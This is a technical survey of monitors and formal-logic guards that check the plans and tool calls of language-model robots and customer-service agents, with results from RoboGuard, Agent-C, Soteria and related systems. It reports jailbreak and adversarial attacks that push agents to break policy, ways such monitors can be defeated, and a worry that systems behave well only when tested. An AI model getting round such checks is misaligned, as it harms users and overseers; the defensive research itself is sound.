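A language model can write a plan for a robot from a request in everyday language, but it does not search an explicit model of the world, and its plan may break rules given in the prompt. The usual remedy is to check the plan against temporal-logic rules before the robot moves.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks each action as a language model proposes it. The system translates English rules into LTL, an expert corrects the formulas, and a monitor rejects any action that would break one. The model then receives an explanation in English and proposes another action. The monitor also rejects "done" if a rule still requires something, such as closing a fridge that the robot has opened.

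They tested GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules at a time. They reported how often the agent completed the task and how often it obeyed all the rules, but not how often it did both. The last column gives the possible range for how often it did both, calculated from the two reported figures.

| Agent | Completed | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 94% | 30% | 24–30% |
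| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| Monitor, unchecked translations | 88% | 94% | 82–88% |
| Monitor, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The monitor barely reduced task completion when the formulas were correct, but mistranslated rules reduced it more. In a second experiment, with rules about the order in which to enter rooms, completion fell from 98% with checked formulas to 76% with unchecked ones, and 16% of runs broke a rule. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, the monitored agent obeyed every rule and completed 98% of its tasks, while the agent with rules in its prompt obeyed them in 34% of runs. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably follow a prompt more reliably. The monitor's perfect compliance also depends on accurate information about the robot's surroundings, which the simulator supplied.

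*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) addresses users who try to make a robot do harm. Its system, RoboGuard, uses a second language model that never receives the user's request. This model takes general rules, such as not harming people, and the robot's current map, and writes LTL formulas for that place. An automaton then checks the whole plan against these formulas.

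They tried to elicit seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, from a robot planner based on GPT-4o. Each attack had 210 simulated trials:

| Request | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template meant to bypass the model's training | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automatically optimised attack | 92.3% | 2.3% |
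| Optimised attack with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | not tested | 5.2% |

The robot completed all the safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. On a physical robot, the optimised attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it, and the robot again completed all ten safe tasks. These samples are small. Even if the trials were independent, RoboGuard could block up to a quarter of safe tasks and still plausibly allow ten out of ten.

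Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a plan that satisfies its formulas, so they trace the remaining failures to missing or wrong formulas. Writing the right formulas sometimes required the second model to infer, for example, that a hammer could serve as a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step before writing formulas, the attack success rate in the office environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. A wrong map would also defeat the check, since the model writes no rule about a person missing from the map.

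*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes the same limit for a planner that builds its behaviour directly from an instruction translated into a formula. The behaviour is correct only relative to the formula, the match between the formula's terms and real objects, and the model of the available actions.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Later systems try to cover more hazards or to reduce the translation problem. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) argues that designers can't list precise rules in advance for homes and offices. A wet-floor sign, for example, is both an obstacle and a warning that the floor nearby may be slippery. *RoboSafe* (2025) uses a vision-language model to check recent actions for violations of temporal rules and the current scene for new dangers. It runs the rules as short programs and, if it finds a violation or danger, blocks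 the action or makes the agent replan.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before planning starts. A language model lists the hazards of a command, and fixed rules then decide whether to authorise it, reject it or refer it to a person. The rules reject a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If a hazard matches no known template, the system prompts a person to write one. This catches some dangers that no existing rule covers, but only if the language model identifies them.

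*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system that learns rules instead. A critic reviews completed runs and turns unsafe or inefficient behaviour into new temporal-logic constraints, and the system removes constraints that trigger too often. Removing them is reasonable if they are only advice about efficiency, but dangerous if they are real prohibitions, since a rule may trigger often precisely because the agent keeps trying to break it.

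Training can also reduce safety violations in plans before they are checked. *EvoPlan* (2026) mentions SafeGen-LLM, which uses rewards from a formal verifier to train language models to write plans. The verifier distinguishes safety violations from other failures, such as a badly formatted plan or a missed goal. Training with rewards doesn't guarantee that the next plan will be safe, so the check is still necessary.

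All of these checks can reduce the number of completed tasks, although this did not happen in the RoboGuard tests. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) therefore measures a "safe success rate" instead of only counting how many actions comply with the rules.

### When no plan satisfies the rules

If the goal conflicts with a rule that is a requirement, the planner should refuse the goal and report that it has done so. In three tests with rules that contradicted the task, Yang, Raman and colleagues found that their monitored agent aborted without entering an unsafe state. The agents that had the rules only in their prompts tried to complete the task anyway and broke the rules.

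RoboGuard falls back on behaviour that satisfies the safety formulas. It is described as following the user's plan as closely as possible, but the published algorithm either accepts the whole plan or replaces it with the safety formulas alone, so one forbidden step can make it discard all the permitted ones.

A more helpful planner would look for the rule that causes the conflict by dropping one rule at a time and planning again in the model, without moving the robot. It would report that rule so that the user can change the goal or someone with the authority can change the rule. The planner should relax a rule by itself only if the designer has ranked that rule below the goal, as Weld and Etzioni do with "restore". It should also distinguish proving that no plan exists from running out of time, because a longer search might still find a safe plan after a timeout.

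An agent can refuse a task most easily before its first action. If it checks one action at a time, it may discover halfway through that the task conflicts with a safety property, when the fridge is open or a heavy object is in its gripper. Stopping there may be unsafe, so such an agent needs a safe way to abandon the task from every point it can reach.

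## Enforcing ordering rules on language-model agents that call tools

A tool-calling agent is a language model that calls functions, or tools, by writing out their names and arguments. In an online shop, for example, one tool finds a customer by email address, another shows the details of an order, and a third issues a refund. Many rules for such agents concern the sequence of their actions. For instance, the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order, and get the customer's approval before it changes one.

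### Tool calls as a trace

Each step of the trace is a tool call. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, record four things about the call at step $t$:

$$e_t = (T_t,\; x_t,\; \sigma_t,\; y_t).$$

$T_t$ is the tool, $x_t$ its arguments, $\sigma_t$ the relevant database values just before the call, and $y_t$ the output. The trace does not include the agent's messages to the customer.

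"Identify the customer before opening an order" is a safety property of these traces because, once the agent has opened an order without identifying the customer, identifying them afterwards does not undo the violation. The rule has the same past-time form as "no Send after FileRead", but it must also connect each order to its customer, so that identifying Anna does not allow the agent to open Ben's order. Plain LTL would need separate labels for every order and customer, so rule languages for tool calls use variables instead. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing monitors can decide rules of this form, such as "an irreversible action on an object requires earlier approval for that object".

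### The order rule in Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, builds rules from five kinds of statement, which "and", "or" and "not" can combine:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | Every call of tool $P$ satisfies a condition |
| Exists | At least one call of $P$ satisfies a condition |
| Before | Every call of $P$ comes after a suitable call of $Q$ |
| After | Every call of $P$ comes before a suitable call of $Q$ |
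| Seq | The run contains a call of $P$ and, later, a suitable call of $Q$ |

Forall and Before express safety properties. The other three require something to happen, so Agent-C can settle them only when the session ends.

Agent-C's main tests use tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. One policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. For opening orders, Agent-C's rule looks like this, with shorter names:

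```
Before(
  open(order), True,
  find(email),
  output(find) != "Error: user not found"
    and owner(order) == output(find)
    and exists(order)
)
```

Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\forall t:\;\; T_t = \text{open} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\;\; & T_{t'} = \text{find} \;\wedge\; y_{t'} \neq \text{error} \\
& \wedge\; \text{owner}_t = y_{t'} \;\wedge\; \text{exists}_t .
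\end{aligned}
$$

The owner comes from the database and the customer's ID from the earlier tool's output, so the agent cannot satisfy the rule just by writing that it has identified someone. As printed, the rule accepts only identification by email. It would need a second alternative to accept a name and zip code.

### Checking a proposed call

Agent-C checks each call before it runs:

1. The language model proposes a call $e$.
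2. Agent-C reads the database values that the rules need for this call.
3. It adds $e$ to the trace so far, $\tau$, and translates the result into a formula $[\![\tau e]\!]$.
4. A solver called Z3 determines whether some finite continuation of the trace satisfies all the rules, $\Psi$. In other words, it checks whether $[\![\tau e]\!] \wedge \Psi$ is satisfiable.
5. If so, the call runs and Agent-C records its output. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

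The fourth step therefore tests directly whether the call would complete a bad prefix.

In one tau-bench task, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera from order W8855135. Suppose the email tool returns the ID "sofia_li". The check then works as follows:

| Proposed call | Earlier calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open W8855135 | None | Rejected, because nobody has been identified |
| Find the customer by email | None | Allowed, returns "sofia_li" |
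| Open W8855135, owned by "sofia_li" | Successful identification | Allowed |
| Open an order owned by someone else | Successful identification | Rejected, because the owner does not match |

Kamath and colleagues also tried this task with DynaGuard, a second language model that judges each action against policies written in English. The agent immediately opened the order and disclosed its details to a customer it had not identified.

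Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can also detect a dead end before the agent enters it. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation email after every refund, but may not send any email after reading a private file. If the agent has already read such a file, issuing a refund would not immediately break either rule, but the agent could no longer satisfy both, so Agent-C rejects the refund.

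### Generating another call

How Agent-C replaces a rejected call depends on its access to the language model. With an open-weight model, it can control each step of generation as the model writes the tool's name and then each argument. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C goes back to the tool's name and makes the rejected choice less likely. With a commercial model, without access to token probabilities, Agent-C has to prompt the model again for a whole new call.

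On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C discarded an average of 18 tokens per request when it backtracked, compared with 257 when it prompted the model again. The agent also completed more tasks with backtracking (42% compared with 37%), and it followed every rule with both methods.

If several attempts fail, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records the error, so the model can take the error into account on its next turn. Agent-C runs a call only if the solver confirms that it is allowed, so it blocks the call if the solver runs out of time.

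When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the trace is allowed to end there. If a required follow-up is missing, the session can end in an error state. The theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end normally.

### A refund rule that allows too much

Another tau-bench policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one task, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the policy in its prompt, tried to make that refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

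Agent-C's rule allows a refund if the payment method matches the original one or has "gift_card" in its name. Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the rule doesn't check whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the rule and go through unless the refund tool rejected it.

### Results on tau-bench

Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. They also wrote 17 tasks for each domain in which the customer tries to make the agent break the policy. Over all these tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Those averages include the adversarial tasks. On ordinary tasks alone, the models started from a higher level:

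| Model and domain | Followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The gains in task success are modest, and Claude's airline gain is about the size of its statistical error. On the adversarial tasks without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the attacker wanted in 29% of retail runs and 12% of airline runs, and GPT-5 did so in 4% and 2%. With Agent-C, all four rates fell to zero.

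The tests with open-weight models also included AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun introduced in 2025. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, 53% of runs succeeded with Agent-C, 37% with AgentSpec and 26% without a guard. On airline tasks, 39% of runs succeeded with AgentSpec and 36% with Agent-C, but agents using AgentSpec broke a rule in a fifth of runs. Ordinary tasks with this model took 44% longer with Agent-C than without a guard.

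### Newer models still break rules

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, including Claude Opus 4.6, on τ²-bench, a later version of tau-bench. Its system, also called Soteria, combines a monitor with planning. Before the first tool call, the language model writes a plan with branches for different tool results, and a program verifier checks every branch against the rules. During the run, the monitor checks each actual call, and if it blocks one, the plan helps the agent find another way to proceed. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, where success again means completing the task without breaking a rule.

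| Guard | Airline: followed the rules | Airline: success | Retail: followed the rules | Retail: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 52.0% | 87.7% | 46.5% |
| AgentSpec | 86.0% | 56.0% | 88.6% | 37.7% |
| Soteria | 100% | 88.0% | 100% | 90.4% |

Opus 4.6 without a guard still broke a rule in more than a tenth of runs. Soteria prevented all violations for this model and three others. Its gains in task success are far larger than Agent-C's, but He and colleagues did not test Agent-C. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than new ones. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard.

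A comparison of Soteria's parts shows the effect of enforcement separately from that of planning. On airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with a verified plan but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% of all tasks without a violation. With the monitor added, it still completed 62%, all without a violation.

### Triggers, contracts and predictions

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger, a condition on the current context and a response, such as blocking the call. This format suits rules like "ask a human before any refund above $100". Kamath and colleagues object that AgentSpec rules cannot refer to the database behind the tools, which the order rule needs to look up an order's owner.

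*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption states what the environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee states what the agent must then do. Both are temporal-logic formulas for finite traces, and they can mention counts and amounts. In one example, the agent needs approval before a refund and may refund at most $42. The paper's system, ContrAgent, blocks a proposed $50 refund even if the agent has approval. When something goes wrong, the contract shows whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

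ContrAgent rewrites each formula after every step, like a planner that uses formula progression. This is fast, taking about 0.16 milliseconds per call in one test, but it can detect a violation later than the first bad prefix. It also checks each contract separately during a run. In the earlier example of the refund and the private file, it would allow the refund and then block the confirmation email.

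Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven customer-service domains. The agent completed 90% of permitted tasks and correctly refused 98% of forbidden ones, compared with 91% and 32% without a guard. With the rules in the prompt instead, it correctly refused 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. With a weaker model, correct refusals fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent.

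ProbGuard, from the group behind AgentSpec, is meant to intervene before a violation is imminent. It learns a Markov chain model of the agent's behavior, uses it to estimate the risk of a future violation, and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold. If 30% of past runs that reached the current situation went on to break a rule, a system with a 20% threshold would intervene, even though most of those runs broke no rule. The estimate may also be wrong when the agent uses a new model or serves new customers.

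| System | What its rules can express | When it intervenes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Triggers and conditions on the current context | When a trigger occurs | No theorem about whole runs |
| Agent-C | Order, arguments, earlier outputs, database values, required follow-ups | Before a call runs | No call it allows completes a bad prefix |
| ContrAgent | Order, arguments, counts, amounts, required follow-ups, assumptions about the environment | Before a call runs, or before a result reaches the agent | Every reported violation is real, but the report may come late |
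| ProbGuard | Rules like AgentSpec's, plus a risk threshold | When the predicted risk is too high | A statistical estimate |

Xiao and colleagues write that Agent-C relies on control over individual tokens. That is true only of its version for open-weight models.

### After a blocked call

An agent whose tool call is blocked still has a task to finish, so it may repeat the call. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compared two ways to handle forbidden calls in *AgentLTL*. The first blocks the call with a warning but allows it if the agent tries again. This improved rule-following for five of seven models, though it cannot guarantee that agents follow the rules. The second ends the run after three violations of the same rule. For four of the models, this was worse than both the warning and no enforcement, because the agents had no chance to recover.

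*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard that only refuses a tool call with one that also names the broken rule and gives a hint. On τ²-bench, five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with hints. The agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the blocked actions with hints, compared with 5.5% with bare refusals. Most blocked actions stayed blocked, which is the right outcome if the customer was not entitled to them.

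### How this differs from a shield that looks ahead

Shields for reinforcement learning, such as the one for the water tank, use a model of the environment to look ahead. Enforcing an ordering rule such as "no Send after FileRead" does not require looking ahead, because the agent can always refrain from the forbidden call.

Looking ahead matters when a rule depends on what a tool will return. Suppose an agent that cancels a flight must have a successful new booking by the end of the session, and the booking tool may return "sold out". A shield that plans for the worst case would make the agent book the new flight before cancelling the old one. Agent-C cannot express this rule because its After statements cannot refer to the results of later calls. It can require the agent to try to book, but a session in which every attempt fails would satisfy that requirement.

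*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the guarantees of AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard as one-step or short-horizon. This understates how well Agent-C enforces its safety rules, since it checks every call throughout the run. But the criticism is fair for consequences that depend on the environment.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the game used for shields to tool-calling agents, with the environment choosing what each tool returns. The shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests calls that bring the task closer to completion. In a travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking and may not book flights under 500 kilometres. If it tries to book first, the shield blocks the call and prompts it to check the distance.

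On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, the shield raised the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks with the open-weight model Gemma 4, the share was 16% without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with the new shield. The game covers only the tools and results in its formal model. A language model has to translate free text into the formal model's terms, and if it misreads a distance, the shield applies the wrong rule.

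### What 100% covers

Agent-C's 100% follows mainly from its design. If the monitor checks every call and blocks every violation, a later check against the same rules should find none. That check can detect a bug, but not a missing or mistaken rule, such as the one for gift cards. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, uses a stricter test that measures violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, 16 for airline tasks and 11 for retail.

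LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, uses a monitor with a machine-checked proof that it applies its formal policy correctly, and no forbidden call ran in the τ²-bench tests. A language model that judged the runs against the full English policy still reported violations in 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% without a guard. Some of the violations reported with LeanGuard were the judge's errors, while others involved requirements that the formal policy left out.

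The guarantee also depends on accurate records. Agent-C's tests added a tool that records the customer's approval. If the agent calls this tool when the customer has not agreed, the trace contains a false approval. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. But in its tests, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect approvals.

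Timing can cause a similar problem. Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the database between its check and the call. LeanGuard records a call before it runs, so the agent cannot issue a second refund while the result of the first is still unknown.

Finally, these monitors check the agent's tool calls, not what it tells people. An agent can follow every rule about tool calls and still give a customer dangerous advice or promise a refund that the shop will not pay. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service and travel tests, attacks that caused harm through the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. Xiao and colleagues found the same limit when they replayed recorded attacks on 22 models. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call.

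## Judging whether enforcement has made the agent safe

A shielded agent is only as safe as its labels, its rule, its model of the environment and the installation of its shield. An examiner has to check each separately, because a proof about one assumes that the others are correct.

### Wrong labels and missing harms

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot make a vision system classify objects correctly. If the labels are wrong, the monitor records no violations in runs where human observers see them. Comparing the labels with a second source, such as human reviewers or a separate sensor, tests whether they are correct.

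A detector's overall accuracy is misleading when the events it detects are rare. If a robot spends 1% of its steps on bombs, a detector that never reports a bomb is right 99% of the time. The examiner needs to know the share of real bomb steps that the detector missed. Misses have a larger effect on rules with memory. For example, the monitor for the three-step bomb rule has to detect all three steps to report one of the shortest violations. If the detector misses each bomb step with probability 0.05, independently of the others, the monitor fails to report 14% of these violations.

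A log can also show no violations because the rule omits a harm, even when every label is correct, as with the refund rule that accepts a stranger's gift card. To find such gaps, the examiner can repeat the author's test on short traces, using forbidden runs written by people who have not read the formula. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests that narrow AI systems could also search for counterexamples and surprising consequences of a specification. No such search can show that the list of harms is complete, so harms revealed by later incidents and near misses have to be added to it.

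### Rules that the tests never triggered

A program that never reads a file trivially obeys "no Send after FileRead", so a test in which it reads no files provides no evidence that the enforcement works. The examiner should therefore check how often each rule's condition became true during the evaluation, and how often the agent then tried to take the forbidden action.

If the agent hardly ever tries to send a message after reading a file, the examiner can make such attempts more likely by starting runs after a file has been read and rewarding the agent for sending. Another test is to damage the rule on purpose, for example by deleting the ban on sending, and repeat the evaluation. If the results stay the same, the evaluation never tested that part of the rule. The examiner also needs the agent's task results, because an agent that does nothing passes many safety tests.

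### When the environment departs from the model

A shield's model may leave out something the environment can do, such as a leak in the water tank. The standard construction in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives no protection after such a departure, because of how it defines the safe states of the game:

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the set of monitor states, and $F$ contains those in which the rule is unbroken. $Q_M$ is the set of model states, and $F_M$ contains those in which everything observed so far fits the model. A combined state therefore counts as safe if the rule is unbroken or the environment has departed from the model.

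The construction treats any departure from the environment model as a permanent win for the agent. If departures counted as losses, the environment could win every game by doing something the model rules out, and no shield would exist. But the shield allows every action that keeps the game in the winning region, so after a departure it allows every action, even if the environment returns to behavior that fits the model.

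Suppose the tank holds exactly 4 litres and its valve has been open for a long time. A leak has raised the outflow to 1.2 litres per second, while the model allows at most 1. The agent closes the valve, which the shield permits at this level.

| Seconds after closing | Real level | Level in whole litres | What the shield can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4 | Nothing unusual |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2 | A fall of 2 litres, which the model rules out |
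| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | Nothing more, since the game already counts as won |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | The tank counts as dry |

The departure is visible two seconds before the violation. The best response is to reopen the valve immediately. This breaks the rule that the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, but the level then falls by at most 0.2 litres per second. The standard shield permits this response, but it also permits leaving the valve closed. An agent trained with the shield has probably never had to make this choice.

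Some departures from the model are invisible. If the tank had started at 4.9 litres, the whole-litre readings would have been 4, 3, 2 and 1, which fit the model. If the model includes probabilities, a departure may show up only in the totals. If a robot that should slip on 10% of its steps slips 150 times in 1,000, no single slip contradicts the model, but the model gives at least 150 slips a probability of less than one in 100,000.

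The designer therefore has to add a check that compares each observation with the model and, when they differ, logs the departure and hands control to a fallback. Ammann describes this arrangement as common in engineered systems. One version, the black-box simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The advanced controller keeps control only while the system will remain in states from which the cautious one can recover, so the designer has to verify only a few steps ahead. If a departure reveals a lasting error in the model, the designer should correct the model and compute a new shield.

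The examiner can test all this in a simulator by adding a leak or a stuck valve, then checking that the log records the departure and that the fallback takes over in time. The examiner can also use the log to check the shield. According to the construction's correctness proof, a violation can occur only if the environment has departed from the model, so a violation with no departure at or before that step points to a bug, a wrong label, or a run that started outside the winning region.

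### States with no permitted action

Within its model, a shield always leaves the agent at least one action. If the list of permitted actions is ever empty, the run may have started outside the winning region, the environment may have departed from the model, or the designer may have built separate shields for separate rules. If one shield permits only "left" and another only "right", each is correct but the agent has no permitted action. Solving a single game for all the rules together avoids this, because it treats such a state as lost and keeps the agent away from it.

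An empty list can also make the software fail, because pre-shielding then divides by a total probability of zero. The program may crash or choose an arbitrary action. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for such states, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action. The examiner should start simulated runs in states outside the winning region and check that the fallback works.

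If no safe action existed from the start and the designer relaxed the requirement, the examiner should ask who approved the relaxed version.

### Checking the installed system

A policy trained with a shield may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on. To measure how much the policy depends on it, the examiner can run the policy in a simulator without the shield and count the violations. A high count is acceptable only if nobody can remove or bypass the shield.

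The examiner should test the real system by submitting a harmless action that a test rule forbids and confirming that the shield blocks it. The examiner should do this for every route by which the agent can act, and repeat it after restarts and software updates. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) raises the same problem for proofs about machines, since even if a proof is correct, a buyer has no simple way of knowing that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

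### Figures to ask for

| Figure | How to report it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Separately for training and use, with the number of episodes, and judged by labels and rules independent of the shield | Wrong labels, missing harms or bugs |
| Interventions | Per 1,000 steps, over time | A policy that still depends on the shield, or a shield that is disconnected if the figure is always zero |
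| Reward lost | Compared with the same learner without a shield | A rule or model that is too strict |
| Departures from the model | Each one with its state, action and observed result, and the time until the fallback took over | A model that leaves out real behaviour |

Each figure can be misleading without the others. In an experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered a package in wind that could push it off course with probability 0.05. Three shields limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% and 5%. The strictest shield led to the fewest violations, so it would have looked best if only violations had been reported. But with that shield the drone flew the long way round a building, and it learned faster and earned more reward with either of the other two shields than with the strictest one or none.

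### What a run without violations proves

Suppose each episode breaks the rule with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no violations in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 episodes, $p$ is 0.000998, so a clean record supports a violation rate below about 0.1%.

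| Episodes without a violation | Highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

One violation in 3,000 episodes raises the limit to about 0.16%. If the developer then changes the agent, they have to restart the count, because the earlier episodes tested a different agent.

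The calculation also depends on what counts as an episode and as a violation. If the program read a private file in only 300 of the 3,000 episodes, the record supports a limit no lower than 1% on how often it sends a message after reading one. If the examiner's detector misses half of all violations, the limit doubles. The 3,000 episodes also provide much less evidence if they repeat nearly the same situation than if they differ.

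In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help from its test driver. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Being 95% confident that the rate is lower would take about three million miles without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that conditions can change after the test. For example, human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

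### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone will not be enough to show that very capable AI systems are safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A system might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. They cite bridges as a precedent for relying on theory. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better.

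"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes that developers provide a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what is acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system or its outputs against both. A shield is a small example of this design. The paper uses "safety" more broadly than is usual in formal verification, for any requirement important enough to need such a guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable with more computation.

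If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99% if $\epsilon$ is 0.00001 but only 37% if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The guarantee is therefore strong only if the model is very accurate or the agent runs for few steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out plans that threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weak because a plan has to work along only one course of events, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

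### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

Dickson doubts that anyone can specify the most important harms, such as misinformation, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Ammann replies that a specification can list states to avoid without capturing everything people value, and that anyone can inspect it. But she accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She considers it better suited to power grids and supply chains.

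The other main objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dickson notes that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, whereas precisely predicting the effects of a new virus could require simulating an entire human body for years. Formal verification helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but it covered only the onboard software. By one estimate that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

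Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. For viruses, she proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one way DNA can cause harm.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests in a comment on Ammann's reply a simpler rule, that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences on an approved list. This rule is an invariant on actions, so a monitor can enforce it without simulating a body. Experts still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and the machine has to resist tampering.

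The dispute is therefore about whether a model can be broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to be useful. The model can represent people as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to check, much as a safety game treats the environment as an opponent. If that set includes everything people might do, there may be no action that is safe against all of it. One critic of Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. The same critic thought monitoring for departures from the model was a good idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That last point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and an operator needs monitoring to find out when it isn't.

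Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. Both points are sound, because explicit assumptions are easier to test but may still be false.

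Ammann also proposes limiting what a dangerous AI system can communicate by requiring it to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is possible. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves almost no room for hidden messages. This works only for problems that can be stated formally and have a unique solution. Another commenter reasonably asked what share of economically valuable work meets those conditions.

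### Where the programme stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a British government research agency. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to build support for deploying powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", but that she now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027 and focuses on formal verification tools, to be applied first to cybersecurity.

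ARIA had already dropped a plan to train specialised AI systems for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon provide many of the necessary abilities. The agency moved the £18 million for the specialised training to the tools.

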